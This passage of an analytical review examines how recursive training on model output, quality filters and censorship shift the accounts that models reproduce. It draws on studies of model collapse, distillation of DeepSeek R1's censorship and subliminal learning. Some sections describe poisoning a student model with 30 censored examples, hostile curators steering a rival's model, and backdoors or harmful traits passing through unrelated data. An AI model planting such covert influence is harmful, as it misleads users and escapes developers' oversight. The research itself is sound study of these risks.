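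Other researchers are more pessimistic. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of language to show that collapse is unavoidable when the training data is entirely synthetic, and estimates how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before collapse becomes a risk. Xie and Hu (2026) warn in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Their warning is convincing for a closed loop, but less so for developers who can go back to an old corpus or collect new human text.

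The optimists' strongest results concern average error, which can stay low while rare information disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues expect developers to avoid a catastrophic rise in average error, but they also expect some rare data to be lost, and consider it unclear how much and how quickly. They calculate that in a simple sampling model, a corpus the size of the public web would take trillions of generations to lose all variety. But an account with only one copy has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first generation.

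Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, examined a more realistic process, in which each generation adds both new human data and new model output to everything collected so far. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the models converge on the true distribution. The error after *t* generations is at most a constant multiplied by:

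*t*^(−min(*p*, *α*))

Here *α* is the human share of each new batch, and *p* measures how quickly the method learns from clean data. If *p* is 0.5 and humans write 60 percent of each batch, halving this upper limit takes four times as many generations. If humans write only 10 percent, it takes 1,024 times as many. The models could therefore improve in theory but hardly at all within a human lifetime.

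A model can also keep producing a category after its typical examples have become scarce. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding new real pictures in every round and deliberately distorting some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Each training set contained only 128 pictures, so the figure cannot be applied to large language models. But the result suggests that counting how often a model mentions a protest could miss the loss of the most important details.

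Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIGMA* another limitation of most of these experiments: they train one model on its own output, while the synthetic text on the web comes from many models. If one model loses an account, others that still produce it could reintroduce it, just as reliable information can reach one model through another in the graph Wu and colleagues use.

### Collapse has no preference for the official account

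In the sampling calculation, a document's chance of disappearing doesn't depend on which account it supports, so a rare government bulletin is as likely to disappear as an equally rare eyewitness report. Under pure replacement, an account's chance of eventually taking over the corpus equals its original share. If 90 of 100 documents about an event mention the killings and 10 give only the official version, the first group will take over in 90 percent of runs.

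Censorship can reverse those odds before any model is trained. If deletions and reprints leave the official version in 83 percent of the documents, it will become the only version in 83 percent of runs. Repeated training can then eliminate an account that censors had only made scarce. But the official version's average share across many runs would still be 83 percent, the same as before training.

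New human text does not necessarily correct this. Wang and colleagues show that if the new text always has the same bias, the models converge on the biased distribution instead of the true one. The source of the new text would then be sustaining the bias, so this would not be epistemic lock-in. Their results imply that if the source gradually became more accurate, the models would too.

Ordinary model collapse therefore cannot by itself explain why a state-approved narrative would become entrenched. The loop would increase that narrative's average share only if something favoured it, such as a filter that makes documents containing it more likely to enter the next training set.

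## What changes when text is filtered before each round of training

Selection is any filtering that makes some texts more likely than others to enter the next training set. Censors select when they delete posts, developers when they remove forbidden subjects from a corpus, and users when they ask a chatbot for several answers and post the one they like best. Without selection, rare accounts of an event disappear at random, whether or not they match the official one, but a filter that favours the official account pushes every generation of models toward it.

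### How a filter changes an account's share

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people choose which outputs a later model trains on. One of its examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. A model trained on them learns what users prefer, even without training on the pictures they rejected.

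The mathematics is simplest when the number of outputs is very large. Suppose a model writes *N* texts about an event. A share *p* of them give one particular account, and the filter passes each of those with probability *w*, the selection weight. That leaves *N* × *p* × *w* texts with the account, out of *N* × (average *w*) texts in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives the account's share of the next training set:

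new share = *p* × *w* / (average *w*)

If the next model reproduces these shares exactly, the same calculation applies to the generation after it. The change in shares depends only on the ratio between the weights, so a filter that passes 10 percent of official texts and 5 percent of dissenting ones changes the shares as much as a filter that passes all the official texts and half the dissenting ones.

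Ferbach and colleagues reach the same equation by imagining a person who chooses among an unlimited number of candidates. They write the weight as e^*r*, where the reward *r* measures how much the person likes the text. If one text is half as likely to be chosen as another, its reward is about 0.69 lower.

An account gains ground if its weight is above the average and loses ground if it is below. As the favoured texts spread, they raise the average, so an account that was once gaining can start to lose. Only the texts with the highest weight are never below average, and the researchers prove that these eventually take over. The average weight changes as follows:

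new average = old average + (variance of the weights / old average)

The texts' shares change quickly while the texts differ a lot in how likely they are to pass the filter, and stop changing once all the remaining texts are equally likely to pass.

The remaining texts can still differ, because those that tie for the highest weight keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a filter passes every version of the official account equally often, a model could keep producing many differently worded versions long after the dissenting account had disappeared. Someone who measured only the variety of the model's wording might not notice the loss.

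Applying a mild filter many times has the same effect as applying a strict one once. If dissenting texts are half as likely as official ones to pass each round, five rounds reduce the ratio of dissenting to official texts as much as a single round in which dissenting texts are 1/32 as likely to pass. A filter that passed dissenting texts 95 percent as often as official ones would be hard to detect in any one training set, but it would halve that ratio in about 14 generations.

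### A worked example

All the inputs here are hypothetical. Suppose a dissenting account makes up 20 percent of the text on an event, the official account makes up the other 80 percent, and a dissenting text is half as likely to pass the filter as an official one. If each model trains only on the filtered output of the last, the dissenting share after one generation is:

(0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.90 = 11.1%

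Repeating the calculation gives a dissenting share of 5.9 percent after two generations and 0.8 percent after five. If there were only 100 texts about the event, 0.8 percent would be less than one dissenting text on average, and chance could easily remove the dissenting view entirely.

Now suppose the developer adds fresh text to every training set and does not filter it. If the fresh text makes up a fraction *f* of the set and the account's share of it is *o*, the account's share *s* changes like this:

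next *s* = *f* × *o* + (1 − *f*) × (*s* × *w*) / (*s* × *w* + 1 − *s*)

The table compares training sets that contain no fresh text with sets in which 20 percent of the text is fresh. The fresh text is either outside data, where the account's share is still 20 percent, or new human writing, where censors have already cut that share to 2 percent.

| Generation | No fresh text | 20% outside data | 20% censored fresh text |
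|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Eventually | 0% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

Outside data keeps the account at about a third of its original share. Censored fresh text also keeps it from disappearing, but at only a tenth of that level, because the final share is roughly proportional to the account's share of the fresh text. A developer could therefore report that a fifth of every training set was newly written by people and still lose most of the account.

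The results depend on how strongly the filter disfavors dissenting texts and how many candidates it chooses from. If dissenting texts were 80 percent as likely to pass instead of half as likely, they would make up 7.6 percent of the total after five generations with no fresh text. If a person with the original two-to-one preference against dissent chose between only two texts at a time, the share would fall to 14.7 percent in the first generation and 3.5 percent by the fifth.

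The example can also show what happens after censorship ends. With 20 percent outside data, if the filter stops once the shares have settled, the account recovers a fifth of the remaining lost ground in each generation, rising from 6.8 to 15.7 percent after five. With no fresh text, if the filter stops after the fifth generation, the account's share stays at 0.8 percent on average. The training loop would then be keeping the account rare without any censorship, but this would not yet be epistemic lock-in, because no contrary evidence is reaching the models.

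### Filters with no political aim

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and the researchers kept 2,500 that a selection rule favoured and trained the generator on them. When the rule favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the generator came to produce mostly airplanes.

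A later version of the rule favoured any picture that the classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. They stayed roughly even when selected pictures made up only a third of the training data and real photographs made up the rest.

The confidence experiment is the more relevant one for text, because developers commonly filter for quality. If a quality classifier scores edited news prose above a witness's hurried post, it will favour whichever side publishes more edited prose. In a country where the state funds most of the news, that is probably the official side, even if the developer lives elsewhere and has no view on the dispute.

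Ferbach and colleagues also prove that adding real data keeps the models within a fixed distance of the original distribution. Their guarantee applies only if the selected share of the training data is below one divided by the number of candidates, or less than a quarter when a user chooses among four pictures. It doesn't cover the worked example, which has 80 percent selected text and unlimited candidates. The account survives in that example, but at a much lower share than it started with.

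### Selection when developers keep the old data

Keeping all the old data prevents most of the damage from unfiltered training. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove that this protection can fail when a filter selects the new data.

One analysis represents the data as points drawn from a multidimensional bell curve. In each generation, the model draws new points, and a selector keeps the fraction closest to a fixed target. The selected points join everything collected so far, and the next model fits a new bell curve to the whole pool. The analysis proves that the pool's average moves to the target and its variance falls to zero. Later models therefore produce points ever closer to the target, even though the original data stays in the pool.

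This happens because the original data makes up a shrinking share of the pool, while every addition is skewed in the same direction. The variance falls at least as fast as a power law, *t*^(−*ψ*), where *t* is the number of generations and *ψ* is a positive number that depends on the selection. Under such a law, variance falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

The two-account example behaves similarly. Suppose the developer keeps the original corpus and adds an equally large batch of filtered model output each generation, with dissenting texts again half as likely to pass the filter. The dissenting account's share of the pool falls from 20 percent to 9.7 percent after five generations, compared with 0.8 percent when the developer discards the old data. It is still 7.4 percent after ten generations and about 2.5 percent after a hundred. The share keeps falling toward zero, but if a generation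 takes a year, most of the loss predicted by the theorem comes too late to matter for current models.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The data follows a bell curve, and each model estimates the curve from the entire pool.
- The selector's score has a single peak at the target, and the original data starts near enough for selection to pull it in.
- The target never moves.
- The selector filters all the new data, so nothing fresh arrives unfiltered.

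Qiao and colleagues also simulated four other distributions, including some with separate clusters and one with many extreme values. This is a useful check because accounts of a protest do not form a bell curve. After 200 generations of accumulation with selection, between 1.5 and 14 percent of the original spread remained, compared with 95 to 104 percent without selection. Increasing each batch from 100 points to 500 made little difference, because larger samples make it less likely that rare data is lost by chance but do not stop a filter from removing it.

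In these simulations, a minority group can survive even when the overall spread shrinks drastically. In a distribution with clusters of unequal size, the smallest cluster still held 16 to 17 percent of the weight after 200 generations with selection, compared with 21 to 28 percent without it. But the smallest cluster disappeared or nearly did when the developer replaced the old data and also selected the new.

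Qiao and colleagues were thinking of hospitals and banks, which can check generated data only against their own incomplete records. Their one test with a language model used Llama 2 and a collection of news summaries. The selector kept the generated texts whose wording overlapped most with its reference articles, which were all about technology. The resulting models did worse on other subjects than models trained on a random selection, and the gap appeared early. The researchers present this as a narrow test, not a full evaluation, but the selection method resembles checking text against a developer's approved collection. Honest texts about subjects missing from that collection would score badly, whether or not the developer wanted to hide them.

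### When a minority of selectors is hostile

The people who select outputs do not always share the same aim. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to choose unpopular outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences. A government could similarly pay commenters to approve official answers and reject others.

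In Wei and Zhang's model, hostile selectors make a fraction *φ* of the choices, and the new share is a weighted average:

new share = (1 − *φ*) × (share after ordinary selection) + *φ* × (share after hostile selection)

Suppose hostile selectors make 20 percent of the choices and always reject the dissenting account. If everyone else is indifferent, the account loses a fifth of its share in each generation and falls from 20 percent to 6.6 percent after five generations. But if everyone else is twice as likely to choose a dissenting text as an official one, the account grows and eventually settles at 60 percent. A small organised group has the most influence on subjects that other people don't care about, which probably include most obscure local events.

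In general, whether the models still move towards what ordinary users prefer depends on the covariance between the two groups' preferences, a measure of whether the groups tend to favour the same outputs. The models do so when the covariance is positive, but may not when it is negative.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, airplanes first. An attack that reversed a carefully chosen 20 percent of the recorded preferences made the generator produce mostly pictures of the lowest-ranked classes. Reversing the same number at random did less damage, and the generator still made a reasonable number of airplanes and cars.

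Adding real photographs moved the classes back towards their proportions in the real data but not towards the users' preferences, so Wei and Zhang consider it an inadequate defence. For a suppressed account, however, returning to the proportions of the real record would be a success, provided that censors had not already altered that record.

### When developers and the public disagree

A developer usually filters text before the public does. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this in two steps. The model's owner chooses what the model learns, and then the public chooses which outputs to share and keep. The researchers assume that selected model output eventually far outweighs the original data.

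If the owner and the public have completely different favourites, the owner decides what survives and the public can only choose among what is left. If the same holds for censorship, readers who wanted to know about a banned protest could make the least evasive permitted answer more common, but could not bring back the forbidden one.

That conclusion assumes that the texts the owner selects from remain close to the model's own output. If the owner selected only from texts the public had chosen to keep, the two selection weights would multiply. For example, if the owner halved a dissenting text's relative chance of being selected and the public doubled it, the share of dissenting texts would not change. Public preference could therefore offset a mild filter, but not one that blocks the dissenting account completely, because zero multiplied by any preference is still zero.

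If the owner and the public share some favourite answers, only those survive. Falahati and colleagues call this a "lowest common denominator" effect. It suggests how omission could spread without anyone insisting on the official account. An answer that describes 1989 as a difficult year for Beijing may satisfy both a censor and a user who wants a quick, polite reply. The censor would reject a detailed account of the killings, and the user would reject an official denunciation of the protesters.

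The researchers also prove a more general limit. When the owner and the public disagree, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve what each alone prefers, give them equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting mixture.

### Alternating between opposed filters

A single fixed preference drives the other accounts out, so using more than one might keep them in. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), each selection uses one of two conflicting preferences, the first with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. If the outputs that the two preferences favour most are far enough apart, both survive even without real data, in shares close to *q* and 1 − *q*.

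The separation matters because a weak preference also lets through a lot of what the other side favours. Suppose one group of selectors is twice as likely to pass the dissenting account, and another is twice as likely to pass the official one. For values of *q* between one third and two thirds, solving the equation for a stable share gives:

final dissenting share = 3*q* − 1

| Selections made by the group favouring the dissenting account | Final dissenting share |
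|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 33% or less | 0% |

Under these hypothetical weights, the account would be lost even if a sizeable minority of selectors were sympathetic to it. The CIFAR-10 experiments in the 2026 paper show a similar pattern. They used entropy, which has a maximum of about 2.30 here, to measure how evenly the pictures were spread across the ten classes. With two preferences, entropy ended at 1.10 when both were applied equally often, 0.79 when one of them had 40 percent of the selections, and no more than 0.11 when it had 10 to 30 percent. With five equally common preferences, it reached 1.69.

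The researchers also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, using two preferred answer lengths. The further apart these were, the more varied the answers remained. Length is easy to measure but is a poor proxy for political viewpoint. The study shows that opposed filters can preserve variety in principle, but not that developers' filters are opposed in the right way or applied often enough.

### How well the equation fits real censorship

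In the simplest equation, one filter treats each account the same way in every generation. Real filters vary by country, so a text that one developer removes may pass another's filter.

Some developers filter out state-approved narratives. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Its developers excluded websites on blocklists of Russian propaganda outlets, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5 percent of the documents.

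This filter works against the Russian state's account, but it also removes independent Russian writing on the same topics. A Russian journalist's investigation of the war could disappear along with the propaganda it contradicts. The model can still learn about the war from text in its other languages, including Ukrainian. Bergmanis and colleagues also removed paragraphs that largely repeated earlier ones, which probably reduces the advantage state media gains from reprinting an article in many places.

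The two-account example does not cover removing a whole topic or using a crude keyword filter in China, because neither account gains on the other. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents about a protest, 800 official and 200 dissenting, and a banned word appears in 99 percent of each kind. The filter leaves eight official documents and two dissenting ones. The dissenting share is still 20 percent, but an account with two copies is far more likely to disappear by chance than one with 200.

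Removing refusals also changes the share of training examples that give each account. Suppose a teacher model responds to 100 questions about an event with 60 refusals, 36 official answers and 4 dissenting ones. If a developer discards the refusals, the dissenting share rises from 4 to 10 percent. There are still nine official answers for every dissenting one, but the student model no longer learns to refuse.

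A constant selection weight may be the least realistic assumption, because writers learn to avoid censorship. Suppose half of the dissenting texts use explicit language, which the filter always blocks, and half use euphemisms, which it always passes. On average, a dissenting text is half as likely to pass as an official one, as in the worked example, so the dissenting share again falls from 20 to 11.1 percent in the first generation. But the dissenting texts that remain are all euphemistic. If later models imitate them, their dissenting output also passes, and the share stays at 11.1 percent instead of falling to 0.8 percent.

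Weekly updates to Chinese keyword lists may add the euphemisms. Readers may also not understand them, so the account could remain in the corpus but inform few people. The share falls to 11.1 percent in the first generation in both cases, so a researcher who measured only that generation could not tell the two apart.

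## Experiments on passing censorship and slant from one model to the next

The selection equation assumes that a new model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data. Experiments show that this is only sometimes true. One student model picked up its teacher's censorship from a few dozen examples, while others trained on hundreds of thousands of the same teacher's outputs and picked up almost none of its censorship.

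### What DeepSeek's distilled models inherited

Naseh and colleagues gathered questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, asked R1 the rest, and kept only the ones it censored. This left 10,030 questions in English. R1 refused about 3 percent of them and answered the others with stock passages praising China.

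The researchers then put the same questions to V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek used in making R1, and to six smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1 | 100%, because of how the researchers chose the questions |
| V3 | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

R1's figure is 100 percent because the test used only questions that R1 had censored. To test R1 on questions chosen differently, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new ones on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions in 86 of those subjects, so the original selection exaggerates the difference between R1 and its students but does not create it.

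The comparison with V3 is harder to interpret because the collection could not include questions that V3 censors but R1 answers. V3's rate of 13.4 percent may therefore understate how much it censors in general. Still, R1 censored far more of these questions than V3 did, which suggests that DeepSeek added or strengthened the censorship while turning V3 into R1.

DeepSeek distilled the six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Each distilled model censored between 15 and 30 of the 10,030 questions, mostly about Tiananmen Square. On those questions, the models typically wrote some reasoning, not always relevant, and then refused. Naseh and colleagues think the distillation data may have included a few censored answers.

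Naseh and colleagues found that almost none of R1's censorship transferred to the models distilled from it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, mistakenly cites their work as showing that the censorship did transfer.

The distilled models may still leave things out. The researchers counted refusals and stock answers, so a fluent reply that omitted the central facts would have passed as uncensored.

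The rates may be low because R1 usually censors without writing any reasoning first. A developer collecting examples of reasoning may discard a response that has none, whatever its subject. DeepSeek has not published the 800,000 samples, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also ran a test with training data they controlled. They added as many as 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples of worked reasoning that other researchers had used for distillation. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these mixtures, then asked each copy 200 other questions about Taiwan from the same collection.

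| Censored examples added to the 1,000 | Share of the 200 Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10 stock answers, chosen at random | 82% |
| 10 stock answers, each on a different aspect of Taiwan | 84.5% |
| 10 identical refusals | 98.5% |
| 30 stock answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Thirty examples made up about 3 percent of the training set. Refusals were more effective than stock answers, perhaps because the refusal was a single repeated sentence, which is easy to memorise. But stock answers are more likely to get past a developer's filters.

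The censorship had little effect on the scores that developers usually watch. The student with no censored examples solved 84.6 percent of 500 maths problems, and the one with 30 solved 81.2 percent. On two other tests of maths and science, the student with 30 did slightly better.

The training had side effects. The student also censored more questions on ten other sensitive subjects, although every added example was about Taiwan. It began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out its reasoning, apparently because it had copied the form of R1's censored answers.

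The most likely explanation for both results is that transfer depends on whether the training set covers the subject. A student trained on a censored teacher's maths has no answers about Taiwan to imitate, so it responds to questions about Taiwan much as it did before. But if the training set includes even a few censored answers about Taiwan, the student gives similar answers to nearly every question on the subject and to some related ones. This makes collections of maths and programming solutions from R1 a safer source than the Magpie datasets.

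The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. In the Taiwan test, 30 examples were enough, or 3 percent of the training set. DeepSeek's training set was 800 times as large, so 3 percent of it would be about 24,000 examples. Nobody knows whether a student would need that many or whether 30 would still be enough. The test questions also came from the same collection as the examples, so they may have been more like the examples than ordinary users' questions would be.

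Coverage may matter for languages too. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. Some decline was likely in any language other than English, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 censored in English, but that doesn't explain why the rate barely fell in Chinese and fell so far in Farsi. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek paid more attention to some languages than others when it trained R1 to censor. If so, a developer who collected R1's answers in Farsi would get a much less censored dataset than one who collected them in Chinese.

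### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning is one known way for a student model to pick up a teacher model's trait from training text that has nothing to do with that trait.

For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent without this training. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can pass through numbers in the same way.

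Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student had started as the same model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem Cloud and colleagues proved that helps explain why. If the two models started with the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher generates, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

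The theorem does not say which traits will transfer or how the numbers carry them. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Token entanglement: inside a model, the probability of a certain number may be linked to the probability of an unrelated word such as "owl", so raising one also raises the other.
- Divergence tokens: most of the numbers carry no signal, and the student learns from the few places where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else.
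- Steering vectors: the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to shift its own activity the same way.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested the third explanation by altering the models' internal activity. They calculated the average difference in a teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love a certain animal. When they removed this difference while the teacher wrote numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the difference directly, the student acquired the preference. The trained student's internal activity had shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

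This account helps explain why some preferences do not transfer and why transfer can fail between different models. In one model, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the corresponding vectors to that model did not make it favour those animals either. Different models represent the same idea by different internal directions, so a pattern that pushes one model towards owls may not have that effect on another.

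Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which saves computation by training a small set of additional parameters instead of the whole model. The strength of the effect also varies greatly from trait to trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models whose teacher models favoured crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65 percent of answers, but those whose teachers favoured owls named owls in only 9 percent.

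*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one of several kinds of "covert influence" that generated data can have on a student model. Another kind may not need a shared starting model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that favourable attitudes to subjects such as Ronald Reagan and Stalin passed between models from different families.

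None of these studies tested political censorship. Egan and colleagues describe a politically biased model that writes code or maths as an example of the danger, but their experiments used preferences for animals. According to a summary on Nature Asia, the traits Cloud and colleagues chose were simple, and more complex ones need further research.

A preference for owls may affect everything a model writes, whereas censorship changes a model's behaviour only when a forbidden subject comes up. A censored model's internal activity while it solves an equation might therefore contain no trace of the censorship. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. A refusal that appears only when someone mentions 1989 has a similar structure.

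The models distilled from R1 don't settle the question, because they started as Qwen and Llama models and R1 did not. Conditions are more favourable for transfer when someone trains a Qwen adapter on a Qwen chat model's output, since both may start from the same parameters and adapters are commonly low-rank. To test this, researchers could have a censored Qwen model write maths solutions, train an uncensored copy of its starting model on them, and check whether the copy begins to evade political questions.

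### When a bias stays stable

A trait that survives one step may still fade over the next few, or it may grow. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when a bias stays within limits. In their model of the loop, developers keep all the old data. In each round they add *m* new examples from people and *k* from the latest model, and then train a new model on everything. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most *δ*, the total change in bias can never exceed:

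((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*

If each model exaggerates a slant in its data by two percentage points and people write half of the new text, the slant can grow by at most four points, however many rounds there are. If people write only a fifth, the limit is ten points. The proof assumes that models trained on more data do not exaggerate more, and that new human text keeps the original proportions. The second assumption would fail if people living under censorship grew more cautious.

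The size of *δ* depends partly on how a model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two thirds of the women are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label will label all of them nurses, while a model that samples labels according to their probability will apply that label two thirds of the time and preserve the original proportions.

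The same arithmetic applies to accounts of an event. Suppose a corpus has 700 official documents and 300 dissenting ones, and each round adds 100 human-written documents in the same proportions and 400 written by the latest model. If the model samples accounts in proportion to their share of the corpus, the dissenting share stays at 30 percent on average. If it always gives the most likely account, all 400 of its documents are official, and the dissenting share falls to 22 percent after one round, 10 percent after ten and eventually 6 percent. This happens without any filter and favours whichever account is more common at the start.

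Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. In the results below, models supplied 80 percent of the new examples in each round.

| Task | Measure of bias | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling small photographs, half of them of dogs | Share labelled "dog" | Rose by 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds |
| Labelling people in photographs of activities such as cooking | Share labelled female, in activities where the true share was about 70% | Rose from about 90% to 97% in 16 rounds |
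| Completing sentences by sampling | Quotation marks per text | Rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds |
| Completing sentences by searching for the likeliest text | Quotation marks per text | Rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds |

The image results fit the theory. The model that labelled dogs copied its training data closely from the start, and its bias hardly changed. The model that labelled people heavily exaggerated the patterns in its training data in the first round, and its bias grew until it could grow little further. For activities where the people in the photographs were mostly men, the share of male labels rose.

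The last result exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated *δ* from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too low, and they had no guarantee that a language model searching for the likeliest text would copy the proportions in its data. They then overtrained the model so that it would reproduce its training examples more closely. This cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8 but made the model much worse at predicting new text.

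Chatbots usually choose words by random sampling, with settings that favour likely words. But on subjects where R1 gives nearly everyone the same stock passage, it behaves much more like the model that calls every woman a nurse.

### Political slant over many generations

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, looked for a growing political slant in GPT-2. They had the model continue US political news and used a classifier to label its articles as left, centre or right. Before any further training, 47.9 percent of the articles were centrist and 46.8 percent leaned right, which leaves about 5 percent on the left. They fine-tuned the model on news and then repeatedly on its own output, up to generation 10. The right-leaning share grew markedly after generation 2 with all three of the text-generation methods they used.

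The researchers changed their conclusion about how to prevent the slant from growing. The first version of the paper, *Bias Amplification* (2024), reported that keeping some of the original articles, or accumulating all the data, reduced the growth. Holistic AI, the company behind the study, reports in a later summary, also called *Bias Amplification*, that neither these methods nor overtraining stopped it. The slant grew even when these measures kept the quality of the text from collapsing, so a developer who monitored only quality could miss it.

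The study used one small model from 2019, and its result depends on the classifier, which might misjudge the odder writing of later generations if it was trained on ordinary news. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also provides contrary evidence. It examines whether particular traits grow as models train on their own output and, as its title indicates, finds that repeating the finetuning mostly changes nothing further.

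In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), Kovač, Perez and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the human text used in training. They ran chains of 20 model generations on Twitter posts by US senators. They classified the posts as left-wing or right-wing and made five collections, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. In each generation, they picked one of four small base models at random, fine-tuned it on a sample of the accumulated data, and added the posts it generated to the pool along with new human ones. Another language model rated the political lean of the output.

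| Lean of the human posts | What happened by the last generation |
|---|---|
| Strongly left | The lean became weaker |
| Moderately left | The lean became stronger |
| Moderately right | The lean switched to the left |
| Strongly right | The lean became weaker |

All four results would follow if every chain were drifting towards the same point, slightly to the left of centre. That point could reflect the base models' lean, since each generation used a fresh base model. GPT-2's drift to the right was also in the direction it already favoured. A slant may therefore persist because each new model already has it from pretraining, rather than because recycled text sustains it.

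Much of the change came from neutral posts replacing extreme ones. The posts were still about politics, and the shares of mildly left-wing and mildly right-wing posts stayed about the same. If writing about a banned protest changed in the same way, propaganda and angry accusations would both become rarer. A test of average slant would show an improvement even if the accusations had contained most of the facts.

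The amount of model text also mattered. In separate tests on ordinary tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no decline in quality and variety when models wrote a sixteenth of the new text. The decline grew as that share rose to about half, and larger shares made little further difference.

They also tested whether the properties of text from one site affect what models write for another. They trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter, had them write for each, and looked for statistical links between the properties of the human text and the later decline in quality and variety. They found 21 significant links, 18 within a single site and three between sites. With 72 possible links between sites, chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5 percent threshold, so these three are no evidence that one site influences another.

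If political slant behaves the same way, censored answers posted on Chinese forums might change how a model writes forum posts in Chinese but have little effect on its encyclopedia articles. However, Kovač and colleagues measured this separation for quality and variety, not for politics, and all their text was in English. Their models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the chains included no step for rejecting a bad model or correcting its output.

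### A gender gap and the value of a control

Researchers can't attribute a change over several generations to model text unless they know what would have happened without it. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) included this comparison in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, a study of gender bias. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions, then trained it on new biographies it had written. In one version, the model completed real biographies after the first 30 tokens, so people had written almost half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

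In the test, the model chose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers calculated how much more often the model was right about one sex than the other. They combined these differences into a single gap by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

| Training after the first round on human text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap at the end |
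|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Completed biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Whole biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Completed biographies, base model restarted each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies, base model restarted each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

This is convincing evidence that model text widened the gap, because repeated training on human text alone did not. With completed biographies and the same model throughout, the model initially recognised female nurses about 9 percentage points more often than male ones, and this gap grew to 43 points. In other professions the gap fluctuated, and in some it narrowed.

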